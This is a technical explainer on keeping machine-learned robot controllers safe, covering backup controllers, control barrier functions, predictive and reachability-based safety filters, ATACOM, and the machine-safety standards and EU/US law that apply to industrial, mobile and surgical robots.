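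The four simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal inside a 5-metre-high space, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground to collect and deliver an imaginary package. The four-legged robot broke its limit if its body dropped below 16 cm, as in a fall, or rose above 80 cm. The table gives the average number of violations, followed by the average return (total reward), over five random seeds. "Adaptive weighting" is Tian and colleagues' method, which learns the weight from reward. The first column shows results for a standard learning algorithm with no backup controller.

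| Task | No backup | Simplex switching | Residual learning | Adaptive weighting | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 74 / 479 | 0 / 385 | 16 / 478 | 40 / 474 | 0 / 478 |
| Glucose | 24 / −155 | 0 / −124 | 48 / −503 | 0 / −384 | 0 / −131 |
| Quadrotor | 2,437 / 0.6 | 50 / 17.5 | 1,259 / 0.4 | 47,150 / 89 | 0 / 741 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,896 / 602 | 0.2 / 1,881 | 523 / 1,494 | 961 / 477 | 0 / 2,015 |

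Residual learning never lets the backup controller override the learned one, and it violated the limits on every task. Adaptive weighting violated them on three tasks, and Cao and colleagues observed that its violations rose dramatically as training reduced the backup controller's weight.

The comparison between AutoSafe and Simplex is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Both methods have a threshold for how much of the ellipsoid's margin must remain when the backup controller takes full control. The table uses a threshold of 0, the very edge of the ellipsoid, for the cart-pole and glucose tasks, and 0.5 for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot. With a threshold of 0, Simplex averaged 54 violations on the quadrotor and 1.4 on the four-legged robot, while AutoSafe averaged 1.0 on each. With a threshold of 0.75, neither AutoSafe nor plain Simplex had any violations on the four tasks.

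A large enough margin eliminated the recorded violations with or without smooth mixing. Mixing mainly helped the policy learn, and only on some tasks. At a threshold of 0.75, AutoSafe's return on the quadrotor was 694, compared with 23 for Simplex. Simplex did better on the four-legged robot, with 1,970 compared with 1,479, and slightly better on the glucose task.

If the certificate had been exact, there would have been no violations even at a threshold of 0. Cao and colleagues computed the ellipsoids from linear approximations of the robots' physics, which were probably not accurate enough for the two more complex robots. Delays between ticks may have contributed to the violations. Each zero in the table is an average over only five training runs. If those runs are independent, a zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in up to 45% of such runs.

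Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, ran the policy 50 times a second, while a separate workstation updated the network. In three runs, the system stayed within its limits while its performance improved and the backup controller's weight fell. In further simulations, the cart and the quadrotor avoided obstacles after the designers adapted the certified set to account for them.

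The experiments did not include a factory arm, a warehouse vehicle or a surgical robot, and no people were close enough to be hurt. Applying AutoSafe to such a machine would require a model good enough to certify a backup controller while the load, the floor and the people around the machine change. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly cautious model limits what the policy can learn. They also acknowledge that the backup controller or the safe set may need to adapt during operation to handle disturbances and moving obstacles.

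### Final authority in the corridor

The corridor robot's backup controller applies full braking, and its certified set contains the states from which full braking stops the robot in time. At 1.5 m/s, the robot must command full braking at least 0.525 m from the person, because it travels 0.15 m during the 0.1 s delay before the brakes engage and needs another 0.375 m to stop. If an engineer forgot the delay and gave the backup controller full control only at 0.375 m, the brakes would engage at 0.225 m and the robot would hit the person at about 0.95 m/s.

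The edge of the set depends on the robot's speed. A robot that has already slowed to 1 m/s needs only 0.27 m to stop, including the delay. A blend that slows the robot early can therefore let it come closer to people before it must brake fully, and the approach is gentler than with a switch that brakes at the last moment. Either design stops the robot in time if the set is correct and the backup controller takes full control at the last tick inside it.

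Now suppose the engineer computes the set correctly but lets the task controller keep a tenth of the weight throughout the braking, perhaps for a smoother ride. If the task controller proposes holding the speed, the robot brakes at 2.7 m/s² instead of 3 and, starting from 0.525 m away, hits the person at about 0.47 m/s. These designs are safe because the set is certified and the backup controller has sole control at the set's edge. The mixture inside the set affects only how well and how smoothly the robot works. A robot that cannot safely stop, such as one holding an instrument inside a patient, cannot use full braking as its backup, so engineers have to find another manoeuvre that they can certify.

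## Correcting each command before it is executed

A safety filter can choose any command the motors can carry out, whereas an optimally interpolated controller can only mix two commands. At each tick, the filter passes on the task controller's command unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe one. As in Simplex, the task controller can be anything, including a vision-language-action model. Engineers have to supply the test for whether a command is safe, and the main methods differ in how they construct this test.

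### Control barrier functions

The most common test uses a control barrier function h, which is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set if h never decreases at the edge. A filter based on this rule alone would do nothing until the last moment. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which would forbid a robot to come any closer to a person than it already is. The modern condition lets h decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

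dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive decay rate. If h starts at h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. If a shove moves the robot out of the set, h becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the robot back.

For most robots the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. By the chain rule, dh/dt is then linear in u, and the filter solves

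minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −γh

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that small computers solve quickly and reliably. If there is only one condition and u has no bounds, a formula gives the answer directly.

For the corridor robot, assume for now that the brakes respond at once. A suitable function is again the distance left over after a full stop:

h = gap − v²/(2 × 3)

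While the person stands still, the gap shrinks at the speed v, and the speed changes at the acceleration u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/3

Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ 3(γh/v − 1)

When the robot moves at 1.5 m/s with a gap of 0.75 m, h is 0.375 m. With γ = 2 per second, u can be at most −1.5, so the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. If the task controller already proposes braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At h = 0 the robot must brake at the full 3 m/s². With γ = 2, the filter allows the robot to hold 1.5 m/s until the gap falls to 1.125 m. Raising γ to 10 lowers that gap to 0.525 m, so the robot brakes later and harder.

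When the robot can only move along a straight line, the filter gives the same commands as the optimally interpolated controller with the same decay rate. Van Wijk and colleagues found the same agreement in their double-integrator simulation. The commands differ once the robot can also steer.

### Planning a safe ending at every tick

Finding a valid h for a complicated robot can be hard. A predictive safety filter needs only a small set of states that are easy to prove safe, such as standing still, and plans a route into it at every tick. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) works as follows:

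1. Search for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the task controller's proposal, respects every limit and ends in the small safe set.
2. If the search succeeds, execute the first command and store the rest of the plan.
3. If it fails, execute the next command of the last stored plan.

The robot therefore always has a safe plan to fall back on, as long as the model is correct. Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding as a variant that simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for a plan.

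A predictive filter can intervene later than a barrier function. At a gap of 0.75 m, the corridor robot can stay at 1.5 m/s for another tick, because it would then have 0.60 m left and need only 0.375 m to stop. At 0.45 m, it must brake at about 1.4 m/s² for one tick and then brake fully.

The disadvantage is the computing time. Schoellig and colleagues note that the search is a quadratic program only if the robot's physics and its limits are linear. Otherwise it is a nonconvex problem, which takes longer to solve, and the search may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) simulated two cars in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*. A barrier function filter took 0.0011 s per command, while a controller that planned ahead took 0.40 s, in which time the corridor robot would travel 0.6 m. Garg and colleagues say that both programs could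 run faster.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Neither method necessarily finds all the states from which the robot could stay safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does, by computing for every state

V(x) = the largest, over all possible command sequences, of the smallest future margin

If the margin is the gap between the robot and the person, V is the smallest that gap will get under the best possible control. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest controlled invariant set. When there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst one at every moment.

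In the corridor, full braking is always the safest action, so V is the function h = gap − v²/6 from above. Few robots have such a simple formula, so engineers usually compute V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the corridor robot's gap and speed need 10,000 points. A robot described by two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate needs 10 billion, and an arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds needs 10²⁸. Derajić therefore considers grid methods impractical in real time and suitable mainly for calculations done in advance.

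Recent work has relaxed this restriction. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's graphics processor. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) train a neural network to approximate V and report accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also train a filter for small racing cars that takes more than 16,000 numbers as input. The filter worked on unfamiliar tracks without retraining and kept a physical radio-controlled car from colliding in real time, one of the strongest hardware results so far. But a network can slightly overestimate V near the edge of the safe set, so it lacks the exact method's guarantee.

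### ATACOM: a policy that can only output safe commands

A filter corrects a command after the policy has chosen it. ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", instead changes what the policy's outputs mean. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, start from a limit k(s) ≤ 0 on the state s and add a variable μ ≥ 0 for the room that is left, so that

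k(s) + μ = 0

The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy this equation form a surface. A point that moves tangentially to a surface stays on it. ATACOM treats the policy's output as a direction along the surface, so even a random output produces a command that respects the limit. The permitted rate of change of μ goes to zero as μ does, so the same output moves the robot towards a limit more slowly as it gets closer. One further term compensates for motion the policy did not cause, such as a person walking, and another pulls the state back if it drifts off the surface. The calculation uses only matrix operations and needs no backup controller.

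Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to train a seven-jointed industrial arm to play air hockey. A policy trained in simulation scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of attempts on the real table. After 3,000 more training episodes on the real robot, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest violation measured in the evaluations was close to zero.

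ATACOM's developers write in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) that the violation "cannot be zero due to discretization". They explain that the method assumes commands change continuously, but a real controller holds each one for a whole tick, during which the robot moves in a straight line off the curved surface. Shorter ticks can make the violation as small as desired. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, with 50 ticks a second and a correct model, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, mostly because of the tick rate and errors in following the commands.

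The developers do not regard this overshoot as a major problem, since real sensors and motors are also inexact. That is reasonable only if engineers place the limit far enough from the table or the person that the largest possible overshoot does no harm.

### When the motors cannot deliver the required command

An engineer might try the simpler function h = gap. But the gap shrinks at the speed v whatever the current acceleration is, so the condition on dh/dt does not restrict the command at all. The usual remedy, which Ames and colleagues describe in a general form, applies the condition twice. It defines

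h₁ = dh/dt + ph

and then requires dh₁/dt ≥ −ph₁.

If p is too large, the robot may be unable to brake as hard as the condition requires. With p = 5 per second, a corridor robot travelling at 1.5 m/s counts as safe at a gap of 0.30 m, where h₁ is zero. The condition then requires braking at 7.5 m/s², but the robot can brake at only 3 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. A collision is unavoidable because the robot needs 0.375 m to stop. With p = 2, the condition never requires more than 3 m/s² at speeds up to 1.5 m/s, but the robot has to start slowing 1.5 m from the person, compared with 1.125 m for the function that includes the braking distance.

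Ames and colleagues also build the motors' limits into h by using the smallest margin along a simulated evasive manoeuvre, much as safe blending does. Backup-based barrier functions use this idea to avoid the problem, but they require more computation at every tick.

### Violations between checks

The guarantees of control barrier functions and ATACOM assume continuous control. Suppose instead that the filter corrects the corridor robot's command ten times a second, with γ set to 20. At a gap of 0.45 m, the filter still allows the robot to continue at 1.5 m/s. By the next correction, the gap is 0.30 m, and the robot will collide at about 0.67 m/s even if it brakes fully.

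Lowering γ to 2 prevents that collision but not all others. If the robot is standing still 1 cm from the person, v is zero, so dh/dt is zero at any acceleration and the filter permits them all. If the policy then outputs 3 m/s² toward the person, the robot would hit them before the next tick, because that acceleration is enough to move it 1.5 cm in that time.

Adding a margin that covers whatever can happen between ticks fixes this problem. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) measures how much of the safe set different margins make unusable, and *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) finds that the necessary margin grows as the time between ticks increases from 0.01 to 0.1 s. In the corridor, a margin of 0.15 m, the distance the robot covers between ticks at full speed, would prevent both collisions, provided the robot brakes fully whenever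 the filter finds no solution. But the robot would also have to stay 0.15 m further away from everyone.

Shorter ticks allow a smaller margin. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a short enough tick restores the guarantee under certain assumptions. The required tick may be shorter than the robot needs, because the proof assumes that the state always drifts at its maximum speed.

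### Errors in the model and the measurements

If a wet floor reduces braking to 2 m/s², a robot that starts full braking at h = 0 and 1.5 m/s hits the person at about 0.87 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the filter keeps the robot only within an enlarged version of the safe set. The added region may include the person's position.

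Garg and colleagues describe the standard ways to handle these errors. One tightens the condition by the most that a bounded disturbance could change dh/dt. Another handles measurement errors by choosing a command that is safe for every state compatible with the sensor readings. If an engineer assumes the weaker braking and a sensor error of up to 0.1 m, the robot in the corridor would start slowing at about 1.41 m instead of 1.125 m.

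Liu and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off in simulation by giving ATACOM a wrong maximum speed for the air hockey arm, between 50% and 150% of the true one. When the assumed maximum was too low, the arm generally committed fewer violations but hit the puck more slowly and scored less often. When it was too high, ATACOM generated commands that the arm could not follow, and violations increased.

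Predictive filters can also fail when the robot deviates slightly from its model, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it permits violations, and they prove that solving it brings the robot back towards the states where the original filter works. This restores safety after a violation but does not reverse any harm done by a collision.

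### Limits that conflict

A robot may have a valid barrier function for every limit and still have no command that satisfies them all. For example, the corridor robot might have to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder to avoid a person ahead, while a nurse pushing a bed close behind would run into it if it braked at more than 1 m/s².

Liu and colleagues observed such conflicts in simulations where a robot had to reach a target among moving obstacles, with 1,000 episodes per setting. The robot succeeded every time when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities and they moved at no more than half its top speed. When ten obstacles moved in circles at up to the robot's top speed, it succeeded in 90% of episodes, and some collisions happened because no command could satisfy all the limits. When the obstacles moved at up to one and a half times the robot's top speed, its success rate was 87%, falling to 58%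 when it had to estimate their velocities from noisy positions. Liu and colleagues recommend better constraint functions based on reachability analysis, which can treat all the limits as one problem but requires the heavy computation described above.

A filter can satisfy every limit and still leave the robot stuck. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, two cars approached an intersection, and an ordinary barrier function made both stop permanently because braking was the safest choice for each at every moment. A version that predicts where the cars will be closest slowed one and sped up the other, so both got through. It took 0.0061 s per command instead of 0.0011 s, and its proof assumes that the motors have no limits. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that a filter can also create resting points to which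 the robot returns after a small push. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still list infeasibility and deadlock as open problems for such filters. A deadlock only delays the robot if it can safely wait, whereas infeasibility means that the filter's program has no solution, which leaves the robot without a certified command.

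### How a slack variable softens a hard limit

To make sure that the program always has a solution, engineers often add a slack variable s ≥ 0 and a penalty with weight p:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² + ps² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh − s

In normal operation the robot then behaves almost as before. But the limit has become a soft constraint, even when a safe command exists.

Suppose the corridor robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s with h = 0, and the task controller proposes holding the speed. Full braking would stop the robot just in time. With slack, the program's solution is to brake at

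3p/(4 + p) m/s²

which is 2.14 m/s² for p = 10 and 2.88 m/s² for p = 100, and never quite 3 m/s² however large p is. The reason is that a very small slack costs almost nothing when the penalty is quadratic, while braking less hard brings the command closer to the proposal. As the robot slows, the penalty has less and less influence. With p = 100, and even if the filter recalculates the command continuously, the robot hits the person at about 0.4 m/s.

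A penalty proportional to s avoids this if its weight is large enough. In this example, however, the necessary weight is 18/v, which is 12 at 1.5 m/s and 60 at 0.3 m/s. It grows without limit as v approaches zero, so no fixed weight is enough at every speed.

Ames and colleagues combine a safety condition with a condition that drives the robot towards its target. Only the second has slack, so when the two conflict, the robot gives up progress rather than safety. If engineers do put slack on a safety limit, the software can at least treat any positive slack as a fault and stop the robot.

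### A test in a model warehouse

In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) tested barrier functions on real robots among walking people. They recorded about 10 minutes of driving for each type of robot and 30 minutes of two pedestrians walking. They used these recordings to train one network to predict each type's motion and others to act as barrier functions for fixed obstacles, pedestrians and other robots. Anything closer than 0.7 m counted as unsafe.

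Each robot chooses from a short list of commands, 35 of them at the highest speed setting, instead of solving a quadratic program. It predicts where each command would lead, allowing for a control delay of 0.1 or 0.2 s, discards any with an unsafe predicted state and picks the remaining one that makes the best progress.

The first experiments covered 27 combinations of obstacles, top speeds and numbers of robots, with ten runs each. All the robots reached their goals without a collision, and the smallest distance in the results was 0.77 m. With one pedestrian present, a single robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s averaged 1.35 m/s. If the 270 runs were independent, the absence of collisions would put the collision rate below about one run in 90, with 95% confidence.

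In the second set, the robots carried out pick-up and delivery tasks under a fleet-management program.

| Robots and top speed | Pedestrians | Minimum distance | Path length | Average speed while moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0.76 m | 17.9 m | 0.66 m/s |
| Four at 1.0 m/s | 2 | 0.71 m | 19.5 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Two at 1.5 m/s | 0 | 0.93 m | 15.7 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Two at 1.5 m/s | 2 | 0.74 m | 18.6 m | 1.03 m/s |

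Dividing path length by speed suggests that keeping clear of two pedestrians lengthened the driving time only modestly, by about 14% for the slower robots and 23% for the faster ones.

The results are good evidence that such filters can work at useful speeds, but they don't establish a hard limit. Farrell and colleagues report in their results that the robots always kept at least 0.7 m away, but write in their conclusion that the robots did so in "nearly all scenarios". The barrier functions are networks fitted to data, with no proof that they satisfy the condition everywhere. The robots' and pedestrians' positions also came from a motion-capture system, which few working warehouses have.

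### Whether to train with the filter active

If a policy learns on a real robot near people, the filter has to be active from the first control step. In simulation, engineers can choose whether to train with it. A policy trained without the filter may learn to drive at full speed towards a person and swerve at the last moment. When the filter later makes the robot brake early, the robot ends up moving slowly close to the person, a situation the policy may never have met in training.

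Training with the filter avoids this mismatch. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the learning algorithm stores the policy's original output instead of the corrected command, so it learns what each output leads to after correction. The drawback is slower learning. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ATACOM hampers exploration most early in training. One reason is that, near a limit, it slows motion directly away from the limit as well as towards it, so a robot near an obstacle has trouble leaving. Their version scales down only the commands that would bring the robot closer to the limit. In simulation, the policy learned considerably faster and eventually performed better on some tasks, and the safety guarantee for a perfect model was unchanged.

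In simulation, a reasonable compromise is to train the policy first without the filter and then with it, so that the policy explores freely before adapting to the corrections. The filter has to stay on after training, because a policy that has learned to rely on it may output a full-speed command at a gap where only the filter makes the robot brake.

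## Safety-rated control systems, standards and law

A safety filter that has to stay on can still fail if a scanner's window gets dirty, a relay contact welds shut, or the computer running the filter crashes. The proofs for filters and backup controllers apply only if none of this happens. Machine-safety engineers assume that every part fails eventually, and they ask how often a failure would leave people unprotected. When a manufacturer guarantees that an arm will stop if someone enters its cell, it means that dangerous failures of the arm's safety function, here a protective stop, are improbable enough for the risk involved.

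### How ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function

ISO 13849-1 is the standard usually used to assess the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how to apply it in a guide and cites a survey in which 90% of 715 respondents used the standard.

Designers begin with a risk assessment that covers every phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and clearing faults. They remove the hazards they can by changing the machine, and assign safety functions to most of the rest. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the current edition by the insurers' umbrella association, lists what each safety function's specification must now contain, including what triggers the function, how the machine reacts, how quickly it must reach a safe state and how it behaves if the power fails.

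Each safety function then receives a required performance level, which depends on the accident it should prevent.

| Injury and exposure | Person can avoid the harm | Person can scarcely avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
| Reversible injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Irreversible injury or death, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Irreversible injury or death, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

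A loaded corridor robot could permanently injure someone, and people cross its path all day. Its protective stop needs performance level d if most of them can step aside at walking pace, or level e if many are patients who cannot.

Designers may lower the result by one level if the hazardous event itself is improbable. They can argue, for example, that the ordinary control system is very reliable. A learned policy's behavior could count toward this argument, but a network with an unknown error rate gives little support for the reduction.

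The levels correspond to bands for the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFH.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Level d therefore means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year would take at least 250 years, on average, to have one.

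### Redundancy and diagnostics

If the protective stop depends on a single chain of parts with a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years, it fails dangerously about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which puts it in level b.

A second, independent chain that can also stop the robot is of limited help if nothing tests the chains, because the first failure goes unnoticed and the robot keeps working with one chain. Over a 20-year life, the chance that both fail is about 24%, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour on average, which is still only level c. If automatic tests catch 90% of first failures, and the robot then stays stopped until someone repairs it, the rate falls roughly tenfold and reaches level d.

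Overheating or a voltage surge may disable both chains at once. If one failure in fifty disables both, that adds about 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the failure rate, more than half of the rate that remained after the tests. Designers therefore have to score at least 65 out of 100 points on a list of countermeasures, such as building the two chains from different technologies.

ISO 13849-1 sorts these structures into categories. Categories B and 1 rely on good components, and category 2 adds regular tests. Category 3 keeps the safety function working after any single fault, and category 4 also keeps it working when undetected faults accumulate. Part 3 of the series, ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers calculating the PFH with Markov models, which follow a system from one failure state to the next.

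Designers add the failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the drives. Three parts with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ each would separately qualify for level d, but their combined rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is level c. Finally, designers compare the achieved level with the required one and validate the whole function by analysis and tests.

### What the failure rate leaves out

The PFH measures how often the protective stop fails, not how the learned policy behaves. A network that drives at people ten times an hour and one that never does can both run under the same level d stop. If the stop failed without being detected, the failure would probably cause an accident within minutes under the first network, but might do no harm for years under the second.

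The policy can invalidate the calculation by triggering the safety function too often. A category 2 system must test the safety function at least 100 times as often as the robot needs it, unless the system tests it at each demand, in time to prevent an accident. If the policy triggers ten protective stops an hour, the tests have to run at least every 3.6 seconds. If retraining makes the policy trigger more stops, engineers may therefore need to recheck the safety system even though they haven't changed any of its parts.

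The PFH also excludes design mistakes. If the designer did not allow for a wet floor, the corridor robot can hit someone even when every component of its protective stop works as specified. Engineers call this a systematic failure because it recurs whenever the same conditions do. IFA warns that the best failure probabilities are worthless if the design neglects such fundamentals. The 2023 edition of the standard requires a plan for preventing systematic failures, but it cannot express the remaining risk as a rate.

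A hard requirement in a factory carries residual risk because the equipment that enforces it has a permitted failure rate. At level d, five hundred robots working 4,000 hours a year each could have up to two dangerous failures a year between them. Most such failures hurt nobody, because a test or a technician usually finds the fault before anyone needs the stop.

### A rated layer beneath the learned controller

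In the usual architecture, the learned policy has no performance level. It runs on an ordinary computer and sends commands to the motors, while a separate safety-rated layer monitors a few simple quantities and can always stop the robot. On a mobile robot, this layer typically consists of a laser scanner, a small safety controller and safety functions inside the motor drives. The architecture resembles Simplex with a stop as the backup controller, except that engineers also have to show how rarely the safety layer's hardware fails.

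The policy and the safety layer must be connected so that the motors run only if the policy commands motion *and* the safety layer permits it. If a programmer joined the two signals with an "or", the policy could keep the robot moving after the scanner had detected a person. IFA's guide prohibits this, and also prohibits ordinary software from overwriting safety-related variables. The most thorough way to separate the ordinary and safety programs is to run them on different controllers.

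Safety also depends on the kind of stop. "Safe torque off" cuts the energy that turns the motors, which is enough for many machines but would leave the corridor robot coasting. "Safe stop 1" brakes before cutting the energy. One version monitors the deceleration, while the other only waits for a set time. Braking from 1.5 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 0.5 s, so a designer might set the timer to that. If the motor then failed to brake, the robot would travel 0.75 m at full speed before the timer ran out, and then coast further. Monitoring would reveal the failure sooner, but the robot would also need a mechanical brake to stop promptly.

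Drives can enforce other limits in the same way, including limits on speed, position and torque. A hard limit on one of these quantities is fairly easy to build into the rated layer. A rule such as "never touch the patient's left arm" is harder to build in because a drive cannot detect what the robot is touching.

The safety filters described earlier, such as control barrier functions, are part of the ordinary control system if they run on the policy's computer and use its camera images, however good their proofs. A filter would count as a safety function only if the filter, its sensors and its computer all met ISO 13849-1 or an equivalent standard. An unrated filter is still useful because the robot needs the rated stop less often, so it loses less time and a hidden fault in the stop is less likely to matter.

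### What changed in ISO 10218:2025

ISO 13849-1 applies to machinery in general, while ISO 10218 specifies which safety functions industrial robots need and at what level. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the 2011 edition. The chapter on robot design roughly tripled in length, and the main changes reflect a move from fences towards software.

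The 2011 edition generally required level d for the safety systems of all robots. The new edition divides robots into two classes. Class I covers robots with moving parts that weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move at no more than 250 mm/s. Their safety functions generally need only level b. All other robots are in class II and need level d. A class I robot can therefore have a cheaper safety system, but the maximum permitted failure rate for its safety functions is ten times that for class II.

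The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a knife, so the assessment has to cover the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Part 2 includes much of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on contact between people and robots, and is the basis for the distance and force limits in the next section.

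The standard now also defines safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. Such a function can keep the stopping distance within the assumed value even if a learned policy moves in ways the designers did not foresee. Robots without these functions need stopping measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of their maximum speed, load and reach. Manufacturers must also assess cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not cover, because an intruder who can change a robot's safety settings could disable its protection without touching the hardware.

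### Mobile robots and surgical robots

ISO 10218 does not cover the corridor robot. Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard excludes medical robots and service robots that interact with the public.

ISO 3691-4, published in 2020 and revised in 2023, is the main international standard for driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses. It specifies performance levels for individual functions, such as level d for detecting people in the vehicle's path. Its requirements also depend on where the vehicle drives, including how much room people have to get out of the way. It leaves the additional hazards of public areas to other standards, so a hospital corridor full of visitors is a harder case than a warehouse aisle where everyone has had training.

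The United States has its own series of standards, ANSI/A3 R15.08. Part 1, from 2020, is for manufacturers of industrial mobile robots, and part 2, from 2023, is for the companies that install them. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported on 30 September that part 3 had completed the series. Part 3 covers the duties of the companies that use the robots, which matter because a new shelf or a changed route can invalidate the original risk assessment.

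Surgical robots fall under medical device standards instead. IEC 80601-2-77, from 2019, sets requirements for their basic safety and "essential performance", meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Manufacturers combine it with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. They identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks, and then judge whether the device's medical benefit outweighs the remaining risk. They also have to keep collecting information after the device is on sale.

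ISO 14971 doesn't prescribe acceptable risk levels, so the manufacturer has to set and defend its own criteria. This makes sense in surgery, where every operation causes some injury and cancelling it may harm the patient more. But it also means that, unlike performance level d, a "safe" label on a surgical robot doesn't correspond to a fixed failure rate.

### European law in December 2026

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the 2006 Machinery Directive still applies to new machines in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly document gives the same date.

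The new regulation explicitly allows for machine-learned safety functions. Before sale, an independent body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and any learned safety system built into a machine. Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. A learned policy that only performs the task, under a conventional safety layer, does not need this assessment. The wording clearly covers a network that keeps learning in use, but is less clear about one whose weights the manufacturer froze before sale.

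The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. None of these duties apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses that the AI Act lists, such as biometric identification |
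| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for equivalent AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The amending regulation also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk duties, and the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French organisation for occupational risks, cautions that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. The high-risk duties still apply directly to medical devices, so from August 2028 a surgical robot with a learned safety component will generally have to satisfy both the medical-device rules and the AI Act, although the Commission may remove overlapping duties.

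The July regulation rewrote the definition that determines whether a robot's AI counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger people. AI intended only to automate work or improve performance does not meet the first criterion, but it can still meet the second. A manufacturer with a safety-rated layer under the learned policy can argue that the policy's failure endangers nobody, because the layer would stop the robot. That argument would be hard to make without the layer.

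Models on sale before the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that retrains a learned safety component may therefore have to determine whether the new network counts as a significant design change.

Companies that want to comply early have few standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the official standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

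### US law

The United States has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. OSHA has traditionally dealt with robots through general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their energy during maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The ANSI robot standards are voluntary, but an inspector can cite them as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. US law makes the employer mainly responsible for safety, whereas European machinery law requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety before the sale.

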